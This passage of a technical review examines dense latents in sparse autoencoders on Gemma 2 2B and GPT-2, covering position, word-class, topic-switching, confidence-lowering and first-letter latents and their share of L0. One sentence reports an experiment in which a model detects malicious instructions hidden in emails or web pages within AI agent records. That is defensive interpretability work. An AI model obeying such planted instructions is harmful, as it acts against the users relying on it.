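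In Qwen, by contrast, the frequencies of the 106 PC1-aligned latents add up to about 27.6, so at least 19 of them must be dense, even if some fire on every token. These latents also take up about 27 of the 64 places on ordinary tokens, which may help to explain why Qwen gains so much from bypass. The dense latents come from a real and important direction in the model, but their own directions depend mostly on the random seed, which makes them an example of unstable dense latents in a stable subspace.

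Most dense latents in Gemma 2 2B don't align with PC1, apart from the opposite pair mentioned earlier. Sun and colleagues report that each latent in this pair has an absolute cosine similarity above 0.75 with PC1, which corresponds to an alignment above 0.56. This is close to the 0.6 that Delisle and Tan require for their stable, highly aligned latents and well above the alignment of most tiles. Delisle and Tan's TopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B has two latents above 0.6, which could be an opposite pair of the same kind.

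Sun and colleagues compared Gemma Scope SAEs with different L0 values and dictionary sizes at layer 12. All of them had PC1-aligned latents, and neither a higher L0 nor a wider dictionary added many more. The number of tiles does grow, at least in GPT-2, where it nearly doubled when $K$ went from 32 to 64. The PC1-aligned pair looks like the ordinary way to represent a signal that varies in both directions, and it probably recurs across seeds.

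However, the two groups may be using "PC1" for different directions. In Gemma 2 2B, PC1 holds 77% of the variance when every token is included but about 15% when special tokens are excluded, as they are in Gemma Scope. The dense pair could therefore track variation among ordinary tokens that has little to do with massive activations. Sun and colleagues couldn't readily interpret the latents most closely aligned with PC1, which didn't fit any of their other categories.

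## Which dense latents track position, word class or the current topic?

Those other categories come from Sun and colleagues' classification of the dense latents in Gemma Scope, which used one SAE with about 16,000 latents for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. Position latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. Meaningful-word latents respond to a token's word class, and context-binding latents seem to follow the current topic. The other three classes are latents that affect how uncertain the model's predictions are, latents that promote or suppress tokens starting with a particular letter, and latents aligned with PC1.

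Each class has an automated test with a cutoff. When a latent passes more than one test, Sun and colleagues put it in the class whose test they trust most. The table lists the tests in order of trust and splits position latents into three types.

| Class | What the test measures | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | Rank correlation with distance from the start of the text | 0.4, either sign |
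| Position in the sentence | Rank correlation with distance from the last full stop | 0.4, either sign |
| Letter | Share of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most that start with the same character | 90% |
| Uncertainty | Share of the encoder vector within ten directions that barely affect next-token scores | 0.2 |
| Context-binding | Share of changes caused by steering that go the intended way | 0.75 |
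| Position in the paragraph | Rank correlation with distance from the last line break | 0.4, either sign |
| Meaningful-word | How well word class predicts firing (AUC) | 0.75 |
| PC1-aligned | Cosine similarity with PC1 | 0.75 |

Sun and colleagues chose the cutoffs by judgement and don't expect the tests to be perfect. The order of the tests also affects the counts. The most common overlaps are between sentence and paragraph latents, and between meaningful-word latents and several other classes. The test for sentence position comes well before the one for paragraph position, and the test for meaningful words comes second to last, so the classification probably undercounts both paragraph and meaningful-word latents. Together, the six classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents.

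### Position

Unlike a topic, position is always present, and it is useful at every token. For example, a full stop is unlikely two words into a sentence and much more likely after thirty, so a model has to track roughly how long the sentence is so far. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is why a model might store position along the same direction at every token. An SAE would then have to use latents for that direction at almost every token. Distances from the start of the sentence also fall on both sides of their average, which suits a pair of latents pointing in opposite directions, one for each side.

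To find position latents, Sun and colleagues ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each through the model and projected the activation at each token onto each dense latent's decoder vector. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this projection and the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so it detects any steadily rising or falling relationship, even a curved one.

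They used the projection instead of the latent's activation because they suspected that a direction encodes position even where the latent is below its threshold. The test therefore classifies directions and doesn't show when a latent fires. If two latents have exactly opposite directions, their projections differ only in sign, so both pass or both fail.

The cutoff correlation of 0.4 is modest, since at that level distance accounts for only 16% (0.4²) of the variation in a latent's activation ranks. The cutoff is not entirely arbitrary, though, because for each kind of position a group of latents stood clearly apart from the rest.

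Sentence and paragraph latents are prominent before layer 10, while latents that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. At layer 5, latent 4341 responds to the beginnings of sentences, especially sentences that introduce a topic. Latent 8680 responds to the beginnings of paragraphs. Its activation pattern stayed the same when Sun and colleagues inserted extra line breaks for formatting, so it seems to follow the real structure of the text, which distance from the last line break only approximates.

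This check matters because a latent can correlate with position for other reasons. For instance, texts often open with titles, dates and names, so a latent for that kind of content would also correlate with distance from the start. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether changing the activations along the position directions changes the model's predictions, so the evidence that the model uses these latents is indirect.

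### Position signals in GPT-2

Position signals also appear in individual neurons, which SAE training can't have created. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons across GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. Only 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. Some of these, mostly in layers 0–2, respond to a token's position and not to the token itself. The recurring neurons as a group fire less often than others in the same layer. The position neurons are evidence that the models represent position, but not that they do so with dense neurons.

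SAEs trained on GPT-2 small have dense latents that track position. In every layer 8 SAE examined in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, whatever its width or training method, the two densest latents are the late-text and early-text latents described earlier.

The third densest latent always fires on the first token, usually with an activation between 14.6 and 14.8. It is active on about 30% of tokens, but the SAEs read texts of 64 tokens, so first tokens make up only 1.6% of the total. About 95% of its activations are therefore on other tokens. These are much weaker and look uninterpretable. The paper conjectures that they are interference from other directions that partly overlap with the first-token direction. If so, the latent represents a sparse signal and is dense only because its threshold is too low to exclude the interference.

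The paper also describes a "repetition" latent that is active on about 20% of tokens. It fires most strongly on highly repetitive text, such as lists of dates, chapter numbers or chess moves, but a random sample of its activations usually shows unrelated passages. Both this latent and the first-token latent always seem to have an opposite partner. Repetition isn't one of the classes in Gemma, but it may be one of the signals behind Gemma's unexplained latents.

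In *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) studied the simplest case, the input to GPT-2's first layer. That input is the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its position, so they could run every combination of token and position through an SAE. About 50 of the SAE's 24,576 latents tracked position, and these were almost entirely separate from the latents that tracked tokens. Most of the position latents covered a single range of positions, though the first few positions had latents of their own.

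A latent like this would be dense on texts of 128 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, if it fired on 13 or more positions. But if it peaked in the middle of the text, its rank correlation with distance from the start would be near zero, and it would fail the test used on Gemma. Gurnee and colleagues instead used mutual information, which detects any dependence on position. So some of the unexplained dense latents in Gemma could be position latents that peak mid-text.

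The frequency of a position latent also depends on text length. A latent that fires on the first 50 tokens has a frequency of 78% on texts of 64 tokens and 5% on texts of 1,024. An SAE can also fail on longer texts. When Chughtai and Lau used texts longer than 128 tokens, latents for early positions started firing at much later ones, and the reconstruction error rose sharply. A latent for arrows in program code even fired on the word fragment "leep". Chughtai and Lau add that SAEs on Pythia models don't seem to have this problem. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which encode position within the attention calculation and add nothing to the residual stream.

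Gemma 2 also uses rotary embeddings, so the model must have computed any position signal in its residual stream. In GPT-2, some of that signal is part of the input.

### Word class

Sun and colleagues tested how well a word's part of speech predicts whether a latent fires. They used 10,000 sentences (about 200,000 tokens) from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English in which every word has a part-of-speech label, and merged similar labels. No single part of speech predicted most latents well. The best predictor was a broad group they call "meaningful words", which covers nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It had an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in the early layers. The narrower group of nouns and proper nouns also did well, while verbs and function words such as articles and prepositions did worse.

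AUC is usually the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, with ties counting as half. The score here is just yes or no, so the formula is simple. Let $q_1$ be the share of meaningful words among the tokens on which the latent fires, and $q_0$ their share among all other tokens. Then

$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1+q_1-q_0).$$

A latent unrelated to word class has $q_1=q_0$ and an AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 0.8 means $q_1$ and $q_0$ differ by 60 percentage points.

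However, a latent can reach 0.8 without firing on most meaningful words. Suppose that half of all tokens are meaningful words and that a latent fires only on some of these:

| Firing frequency | Share of meaningful words on which it fires | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.78 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.81 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 100% | 1.00 |

Even the latent in the first row passes the 0.75 cutoff, although it doesn't activate on four out of five meaningful words. Such latents may be common. In layers 0–4, Sun and colleagues found spikes in the number of latents just above the 5% and 10% frequency thresholds, but not at 20% or 30%. They found that the latents in these spikes were mostly related to part of speech, and they attribute the spikes to variation in SAE training.

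They conclude that the model may have a dense subspace that tracks whether a word is meaningful. Many of these latents could be explained equally well as each tracking a narrower set of words that all happen to be meaningful. Latent 7507 at layer 3, for example, fires selectively on proper nouns. The clearest evidence that the model tracks meaningfulness itself would be latents with a frequency near 50% and an AUC well above 0.8, because these would have to fire on most meaningful words and few others.

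Models do represent grammar in other ways. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons throughout GPT-2 that respond to plurals, negation or particular verb forms.

### Pairs that switch with the topic

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active for long stretches of text that position can't explain. Sun and colleagues measured this by dividing a latent's average run of consecutive firings by the length expected if it fired independently on each token. That expected length is $1/(1-p)$ tokens for a latent with frequency $p$, or about 1.4 tokens at a frequency of 30%.

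In an opposite pair of such latents, the active one often changes when the text moves to a new topic or entity. At layer 12, for example, latent 7541 is active on facts about a casino in one text, and latent 2009 is active on the search for a buyer. In another text, 7541 is active on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. A pair at layer 13 separates children's mental health from mentions of a podcast in one text, and a restaurant chain's promotions from its financial results in another.

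When Sun and colleagues gave a language model five passages from the same text that activate latent 7541, it usually wrote a specific explanation, such as references to a particular book series or band. When the five passages came from different texts, its explanations were vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

They therefore suggest the "binding" hypothesis, that these directions work like registers, which temporarily hold whichever concept is active. A direction would then have no fixed meaning, and the concepts attached to its two ends would depend on the text.

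Switching alone is weak evidence for this. An opposite pair that represents any slowly varying signal would also produce long runs and occasional switches.

### The steering experiment

Sun and colleagues tested the hypothesis by changing the activations. They gave Gemma 2 2B texts of at least 400 tokens from the RedPajama dataset, each ending after a line break, and collected the phrases of five or more tokens on which each latent in a pair had fired. The model then continued each text once without steering, once steered towards the first latent, and once steered towards the second. To steer, they removed the component of the last token's activation along the pair's directions and added the chosen latent's vector at twice its previous strength in that text.

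A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, classified each continuation as closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear. An unsteered continuation might already resemble one set of phrases, so Sun and colleagues looked only at cases where steering changed the verdict. They measured the share of these changes, or "flips", that went in the intended direction.

If steering only disrupted the text, about half of the flips should go each way. For several pairs in the middle layers, more than three-quarters went the intended way, including 76.5% for one pair at layer 12 and 81.5% for the pair at layer 13 described above. Sun and colleagues included only pairs with at least 40 flips. With 40 flips, chance alone would send 30 or more the intended way about once in 900 tries. The pairs that did badly in the same experiment are also an informal control, showing that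 the procedure doesn't succeed with every pair.

The measure leaves out continuations whose verdict didn't change, so it shows how reliable the direction of the effect is but not how often steering has an effect.

Sun and colleagues then had the judge compare the continuations with phrases on which the same latents had fired in other texts. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, in layers 12 to 17, the judge's verdict was unclear 2.4% to 5.1% of the time when the phrases came from the same text and 53% to 80% of the time when they came from other texts.

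### Is it binding?

Part of the gap between these rates comes from the design of the comparison, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that the latents' meaning depends on the text. Phrases from the same text share names, vocabulary and subject matter with the continuation, which lets a judge match them easily even for latents with a constant meaning. Phrases from other texts lack these clues, so we should expect many more unclear verdicts for them whether or not the latents' meaning depends on the text.

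The shared context makes it easier for the judge to choose a set of phrases, but it doesn't explain which way the flips go, because the judge can't tell from it which way the model was steered. The flips are therefore better evidence than the unclear rates, and they show that the direction affects which part of the earlier text the model returns to.

A direction with a constant but abstract meaning could also produce that effect. Suppose one end of the direction means "background information" and the other means "recent events". In a text about a casino for sale, steering towards the first end would produce facts about the casino, and steering towards the second would produce news of the sale. The judge would see specific, relevant content in both cases, although the direction means the same thing in every text. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily rule out such a meaning.

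Of the ten vague explanations listed for latent 7541 with passages from different texts, at least four describe references to something specific or named. This hints faintly at a common pattern, but a description that broad would fit most ordinary prose.

A third possibility is that the direction mixes many ordinary topics. Suppose the model's directions for casinos and healthcare have small positive components along the pair's line, while those for press conferences and business sales have small negative ones. Any one text contains only a few topics, so the active side would appear to track specific concepts, and steering would favor some of them over others. Across texts, the concepts on each side would have nothing in common. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features like this one.

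Researchers could test these explanations by joining the same two passages in both orders and checking which latent fires on each. If the direction is a mixture of topics, a passage about casinos should nearly always activate the same latent, whatever text it appears in. If the direction is a register, the latent could depend on the order of the passages or on what else the text contains. If the direction has a constant abstract meaning, the latent should depend on the passage's role, such as background or news.

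The audit of signed latents by Wieciech and colleagues described earlier doesn't settle the question, because its results are compatible with all three explanations.

### Signals that change slowly

Dense context-binding pairs are not the only latents that carry information from earlier text. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long the signal along a latent's direction lasts after the latent fires. Let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the projection of the activation at token $t$ onto the decoder vector of latent $j$, and $f_j^{(t)}$ the latent's activation there. Its persistence after $\tau$ tokens is

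$$R_j(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)}\,\big|\,f_j^{(t)}>0\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\,\big|\,f_j^{(t)}>0\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}.$$

A value of 1 means that the projection is still as far above average as it was when the latent fired, and 0 means that it has returned to average. Luo and colleagues measured this in ordinary SAEs at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the same layer as three of the context-binding pairs. They also joined sentences from different documents, which preserves the structure of each sentence but not the document's topic. Persistence fell more slowly in real documents than in the joined text, so part of the signal depends on the wider text.

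Luo and colleagues also found that adding a weighted copy of an earlier token's latent activations to the reconstruction reduced the error, though by less the further back that token was. Activations from shuffled documents gave no improvement. The rate of decay varied widely between latents. The study didn't examine dense latents separately, but measuring $R_j(\tau)$ for the context-binding pairs would show whether the signal itself lasts or whether the latents keep firing in response to new tokens.

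Some newer SAEs are trained to find signals that change slowly across a text. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) set aside 20% of the latents as "high-level" and added a loss that is lower when high-level activations are similar on adjacent tokens and different on unrelated texts. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75–76% for ordinary SAEs, and its latents let probes predict a text's subject more accurately.

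Bhalla and colleagues also joined unrelated texts, including a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin and an article about *Animal Farm*, and looked at the temporal SAE's eight most active latents. Different latents switched on and off as the text changed, and their written explanations mostly fitted the content. In a similar test, the most active latents of an ordinary SAE stayed on across all the texts and fluctuated from token to token. Some of the temporal SAE's latents also kept firing in later, unrelated passages, and the paper suggests this may be because the model retains earlier context.

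These latents matter for the binding question because they seem to keep the same meaning in different texts. Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B therefore contains topic signals that don't need a register. That makes the mixture explanation more plausible for the dense pairs, but the layer could still have a register as well.

The division into high-level and low-level latents may be less reliable than it first appeared. Bhalla and colleagues found that high-level latents changed more smoothly than low-level ones in both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. When Luo and colleagues trained their own version, they found the same in Gemma but the opposite in Pythia, and the two groups didn't clearly differ in persistence.

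Luo and colleagues let training determine how long each latent's signal lasts. Their SAE computes an ordinary sparse activation $a_j^{(t)}$ for each latent and adds it to a running state:

$$h_j^{(t)}=\lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}.$$

The decoder uses the state $h_j$ instead of the activation. If the latent doesn't fire again, its state halves in about 7 tokens for $\lambda_j = 0.9$ and about 69 tokens for $\lambda_j = 0.99$. Most latents learned short timescales. The slowest 1%, about 160 latents, predicted the subject of a text nearly as well as latents selected using the subject labels. The slower latents fired relatively often on punctuation and conjunctions, and the faster ones on nouns.

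The state is designed to carry information from earlier tokens, so accurate predictions from it don't prove that the language model itself still holds that information. Testing the model's own activations is more informative. Luo and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B records of an AI agent's work, some with malicious instructions hidden in an email or web page, and asked it whether such instructions were present. Shifting the activation along directions built from the slow latents moved the answer towards "yes" or "no" more strongly and consistently than shifting it along directions from ordinary SAEs, even hundreds of tokens after the hidden text.

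In this design, a latent can fire rarely and still contribute to the reconstruction of every token. A latent with $\lambda_j=0.99$ that fires once every 100 tokens has a firing frequency of 1%, but its state never falls below about 37% of its peak between firings. Luo and colleagues limit the number of activations but not the number of positive states. When they allowed the decoder only 20 states per token, matching the number of latents the ordinary SAEs use per token, the reconstruction stayed within the ordinary SAEs' range. Some signals that an ordinary SAE can represent only with a dense latent may therefore need only occasional updates.

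## Which dense latents influence the model's output?

Most position and context-binding latents are in early or middle layers, so they can affect the next-token prediction only through later layers. Letter latents and uncertainty latents are most prominent at the end of the model. Letter latents raise or lower the scores of many tokens at once. Uncertainty latents, which Sun and colleagues call nullspace latents, lie partly in directions that hardly affect the scores, but at least one of them changes the confidence of the prediction.

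### Directions that barely affect the scores

The unembedding matrix $\mathbf{W}_U$ turns a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ numbers into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Its singular value decomposition shows how much each direction in the residual stream contributes:

$$\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{x}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma_j\,(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_j .$$

The $\mathbf{v}_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream, and each $\mathbf{u}_j$ is a pattern of scores over the vocabulary. The singular value $\sigma_j$ sets how strongly a component along $\mathbf{v}_j$ changes the scores. If $\sigma_j$ is close to zero, even a large component has almost no effect. The directions with the smallest singular values make up the quasi-nullspace.

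Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the singular values of GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th, which leaves about a dozen directions that barely affect the model's output scores. This is surprising because the matrix turns only 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, so one would expect the model to need every dimension.

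These directions can still hold a lot of the residual stream's length. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in Meta's LLaMa 2 models. In the 13B model, an early feed-forward block adds a very long vector to the first token. This vector lies almost entirely within that 5% and stays there until the last few layers. Massive activations of this kind create attention sinks.

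Cancedda had suspected that models use these directions to carry information over long stretches of text without disturbing the next prediction. Removing them raised the next-token loss sharply, but the loss no longer rose sharply when Cancedda instead swapped their contents between texts, which left the first token unchanged. Most of their importance in LLaMa 2 therefore comes from the attention sink at the first token, and a signal that appears on only one token per text can't produce a dense latent.

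The three studies also draw the boundary in different places:

| Study | Model | Directions counted | Share of all dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancedda | LLaMa 2 13B | 256 | 5% |
| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 12 | 1.6% |
| Stolfo and colleagues | LLaMa 2 7B | 40 | 1% |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 0.4% |

Cancedda's result about length covers a much wider band than the ten directions that Sun and colleagues use, so it doesn't show that those ten directions account for much of the length in Gemma.

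### How extra length lowers confidence

The model rescales the vector just before the unembedding. Gemma 2 uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. (It also multiplies each entry by a learned constant, which we can treat as part of $\mathbf{W}_U$.) Split the vector into a part $\mathbf{r}$ that affects the scores and a perpendicular part $\mathbf{z}$ in the quasi-nullspace. Adding $\mathbf{z}$ leaves $\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{x}$ almost unchanged but makes the vector longer, so the model divides by a larger number. Every score shrinks by the same factor:

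$$c=\frac{\|\mathbf{r}\|}{\sqrt{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2+\|\mathbf{z}\|^2}} .$$

Suppose $\mathbf{r}$ has length 30 and gives three candidate tokens the scores 5, 3 and 1. Adding a component of length 40 in the quasi-nullspace increases the vector's length to 50, so $c$ is 0.6.

| Token | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 86.7% | 3.0 | 71.8% |
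| B | 3 | 11.7% | 1.8 | 21.6% |
| C | 1 | 1.6% | 0.6 | 6.5% |

The ranking stays the same, but the gaps between the scores are smaller, and the probabilities depend only on those gaps. The entropy, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is, rises from 0.64 to 1.08 bits. (It would be 0 if the model were certain and 1.58 if the three tokens were equally likely.)

The training loss is very high when a model confidently predicts the wrong token. Adding length here can reduce that loss because it lowers the model's confidence without changing which token it ranks highest.

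Stolfo and colleagues showed that some neurons work this way. These "entropy neurons" are in the last feed-forward layer and have unusually large output weights but little direct effect on the scores. Training with weight decay shrinks large weights that don't help, so the neurons must be useful for some other reason. In GPT-2 small, six of them write almost entirely into the quasi-nullspace.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the test with the normalization's divisor held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for the entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

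They found similar neurons in several other model families, including Gemma 2B, the predecessor of the model Sun and colleagues studied. In a case study on repeated text, which a model can continue by copying, the entropy neurons made the predictions less confident.

### Nullspace latents at layer 25

An SAE trained on the last layer has to reconstruct any such signal, and a signal that adjusts confidence is useful on every token. The workshop paper *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* had already reported that dense latents reconstruct part of this region. Sun and colleagues measured how far each latent at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B points into it. With $\mathbf{w}_i$ as the latent's encoder vector, they calculated the share of its length in the last ten singular directions:

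$$\alpha_{10}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{j=n-9}^{n}(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{w}_i)^2}}{\|\mathbf{w}_i\|} .$$

(The formula printed in the paper doesn't square the projections. The latents in an opposite pair would then have opposite signs and couldn't both pass the test. But Sun and colleagues mention picking one latent from each pair that passed, so they probably used the version with squares.)

A random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a share of about 0.07. Sun and colleagues count a latent as nullspace-aligned if its share is above 0.2. Only about 65 latents (0.4%) are above this threshold. Three-quarters of them are dense, and these dense ones make up 40% of all the dense latents at this layer. About 0.4% of the other latents are dense.

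The cutoff is loose, however. A latent with a share of 0.2 has only 4% of its squared length in the ten directions. This group also contains more than 40 dense latents. Even if they all came in opposite pairs, they would lie along about twenty different lines, and ten dimensions have room for only ten perpendicular lines. Many of these latents must therefore overlap with one another or point mostly outside the quasi-nullspace.

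The dense nullspace latents are hard to interpret from the text on which they fire. The tokens they promote most don't help either, since these are typically "under-trained" tokens, which the model rarely saw in training. One would expect this from directions that barely change any score.

### Does latent 14325 control confidence?

Alignment alone doesn't show that a latent affects anything, so Sun and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, changed activations inside the running model. For each latent with a share above 0.3, they set the activation's component along the latent's decoder vector to the decoder bias's component along that vector. They tested one latent from each opposite pair on 10,000 tokens.

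Some latents changed the entropy much more than randomly chosen ones did, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. Fixing the signal along its direction lowered the entropy, so that signal normally makes the model less certain. The change was substantially smaller when Sun and colleagues repeated the test with the normalization's divisor frozen.

The frozen test is especially informative at layer 25 because only the normalization and the unembedding follow it. A change there can affect the scores either directly or through the divisor, and freezing the divisor blocks the second route. A large part of the effect must therefore come from the vector's length, as it does with entropy neurons.

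One weakness is that the fixed value might differ from the component's average. Suppose the average is 40 units and the decoder bias supplies only 30. Fixing the component at 30 would shorten the vector on a typical token and lower the entropy, even if the component were the same on every token. Replacing the component with its average, as Stolfo and colleagues did with neurons, would avoid this problem.

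The combined activation of latent 14325 and its opposite partner, 13748, correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's predictions, so the signal varies with the model's uncertainty. The correlation alone can't show that the signal causes the uncertainty, but the intervention makes a causal effect much more likely.

An opposite pair of latents can use this signal to raise and lower confidence steadily only if the component stays mostly on one side of zero. The vector's length depends on the square of the component, so a component that swung evenly around zero would lower confidence at both ends. The decoder bias could supply a typical value, with one latent adding to it and the other subtracting from it. Dense latents tend to have decoder vectors that align with the decoder bias, according to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* and to Sun and colleagues, who found a group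 of such latents across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. Neither paper says whether this alignment holds for nullspace latents in particular.

Latent 14325 may also not be a natural unit, since individual dense latents change with the random seed even when their subspace doesn't. Another SAE could divide the same signal among several latents. Sun and colleagues don't trace the signal back to particular neurons. Comparing the latent's decoder vector with the output weights of Gemma's final-layer neurons would show whether entropy neurons produce it.

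### The other nullspace latents

Sun and colleagues speculate that the nullspace latents with a negligible effect on the entropy might track different signals, such as the one behind attention sinks.

Cancedda's results make that explanation doubtful for dense latents. In LLaMa 2 13B, the attention-sink signal is strongest at the first token, and the last few layers erase it. From about layer 13, other tokens that received a lot of attention from most later tokens had unusually large components in the quasi-nullspace, but they made up only 3% of the cases examined. A latent that fired only on such tokens would be well below the 10% threshold. However, Gemma 2 may differ from LLaMa 2, and the 3% depends on cutoffs that Cancedda chose by hand.

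A latent that lies mostly in the quasi-nullspace at the last layer and doesn't affect the entropy has almost no other way to influence the prediction. It could be left over from a signal that earlier layers used. It could still affect the prediction through the part of its direction outside the quasi-nullspace, and an entropy test would miss a change that made one token more likely and another less likely by a similar amount.

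### Letter latents

Letter latents directly change token scores. To find them, Sun and colleagues multiplied each latent's decoder vector by the unembedding matrix, which shows how much the latent raises or lowers each token's score. They counted a latent as a letter latent if at least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes most, or at least 90 of the 100 it suppresses most, began with the same character, ignoring a leading space.

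At layer 25 they found 114 letter latents, including the 21 dense ones that make up a fifth of the layer's dense latents. The letter is the first letter of the next token, not of the token that the model has just read, which earlier work had linked to other latents. Here are five examples:

| Latent | Letter or prefix | Firing frequency | Share of top 100 with the same first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
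| 15287 | R | 16% | 98% |
| 4664 | C | 14% | 93% |
| 2651 | U | 11% | 93% |
| 357 | B, mostly "br" | 0.6% | 91% |
| 14857 | C, mostly "cu" | 0.6% | 91% |

The dense latents affect many short tokens that share only a first letter, and rarer latents affect longer tokens that share a prefix. Sun and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a broad feature among several narrower latents. They suggest that the frequency of letter combinations in text may cause the splitting.

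The dense letter latents fire far more often than tokens starting with their letters appear. Latent 2651 fires on one token in nine, but far fewer tokens are followed by one that starts with "u", so it must often fire where a "u" token is only somewhat more or less likely than usual. Sun and colleagues list seven dense single-letter latents whose frequencies add up to 0.99, so together they account for about one active latent per token on average.

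The test uses only the decoder vector, without changing the model's activations. This matters less at the last layer than elsewhere, because no later layer can transform the latent's contribution. The calculation is therefore close to the latent's real effect on the scores, apart from the normalization.

It is less clear whether the model itself has a signal for each letter. Gemma's vocabulary is many times larger than the SAE's 16,384 latents, so the SAE can't give each possible next token its own latent. If tokens with the same first letter have similar rows in the unembedding matrix, one latent for the whole group could efficiently approximate many separate token predictions. This would also help explain why letter latents are dense only at the last layer, where the residual stream mostly has to encode the next token. Sun and colleagues don't test this, but one could check whether fixing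 a letter latent's direction changes the scores of all the tokens in its group or mainly the few that were already likely.

### How dense latents change across layers

Sun and colleagues counted the dense latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, using thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Apart from the early spikes in word-class latents, the share of dense latents hardly changes from layer 5 to layer 23 at any threshold. It then rises in the last two layers, where letter and nullspace latents become common.

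The number of dense latents is stable across layers, but what they represent changes. Sun and colleagues compared the layers' dense subspaces using principal angles, which are the angles between two subspaces' closest directions, then between the closest directions perpendicular to those, and so on. The floor and a wall of a room share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°. They used the median angle, which is near 0° for subspaces that largely overlap and near 90° for unrelated ones.

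With latents above 20% density, the last few layers form a third group, in addition to the two described earlier (layers 0–4 and 10–22), and have large angles with all earlier layers. The same three groups appear at a 10% threshold, but the layers within each group are less alike, which suggests that latents between 10% and 20% density vary more from layer to layer.

The large angles at the end imply that many of the middle layers' dense directions have dropped out of the dense subspace. If the last layers had kept those directions and added new ones, the older subspace would lie inside the newer one and the angles would be close to 0°. The model may have erased the missing directions, as LLaMa 2 13B erases its attention-sink vector, or their latents may fire on less than 20% of tokens in the last layers.

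## How do dense latents affect reported sparsity and interpretability?

A dictionary may have only a few dozen dense latents among many thousands, but several of them are active on almost every token. Dense latents can therefore account for a good part of L0, the average number of latents active per token. They hardly change the usual interpretability score, because it is an average over latents and few latents are dense.

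### How much of L0 goes to dense latents

L0 is the sum of the firing frequencies, so the dense latents' share of it is

$$s_D=\frac{1}{L_0}\sum_{i\in D}p_i,$$

where $D$ is the set of dense latents. Take an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, and suppose that 40 of its latents are dense, with a mean frequency of 30%. Those 40 latents add $40\times 0.3=12$ to L0, which is 19% of the total, although they are only 0.24% of the dictionary. Here is how that SAE compares with one that has the same size and L0 but no dense latents:

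| | 40 dense latents | No dense latents |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 64 | 64 |
| Dense latents active per token | 12 | 0 |
| Other latents active per token | 52 | 64 |
| Mean frequency of the other latents | 0.32% | 0.39% |

On an average token, the first SAE has 52 non-dense latents active, the same as an SAE with an L0 of 52 and no dense latents. In a TopK SAE, this number also varies from token to token. With k = 64, if 20 dense latents fire, only 44 rarer ones can. A JumpReLU SAE has no fixed total, so extra dense latents raise L0 on that token without displacing rarer ones.

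The second SAE doesn't necessarily describe rare features better. If the activations contain a position signal, for example, an SAE without dense latents has to reconstruct it with narrower latents or leave it out. If more than 12 of these narrower latents are active per token, fewer than 52 active latents remain for the rarer features.

### What published frequencies reveal

Published counts of frequent latents rarely show how much of L0 those latents account for. In June 2024, Cunningham and Conerly at Anthropic compared SAEs by counting the latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens. A Gated SAE with an L0 of 37 had eight. Each could add between 0.01 and 1 to L0, so together they account for between 0.2% and 22% of it. A TopK SAE with $K=50$ had 261 such latents, which account for at least 5% of its L0 and possibly far more.

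By the same reasoning, the 105 or so dense latents at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B add at least about 10.5 to L0, because each fires on more than 10% of tokens. If the total L0 were 100, they would account for over a tenth of it.

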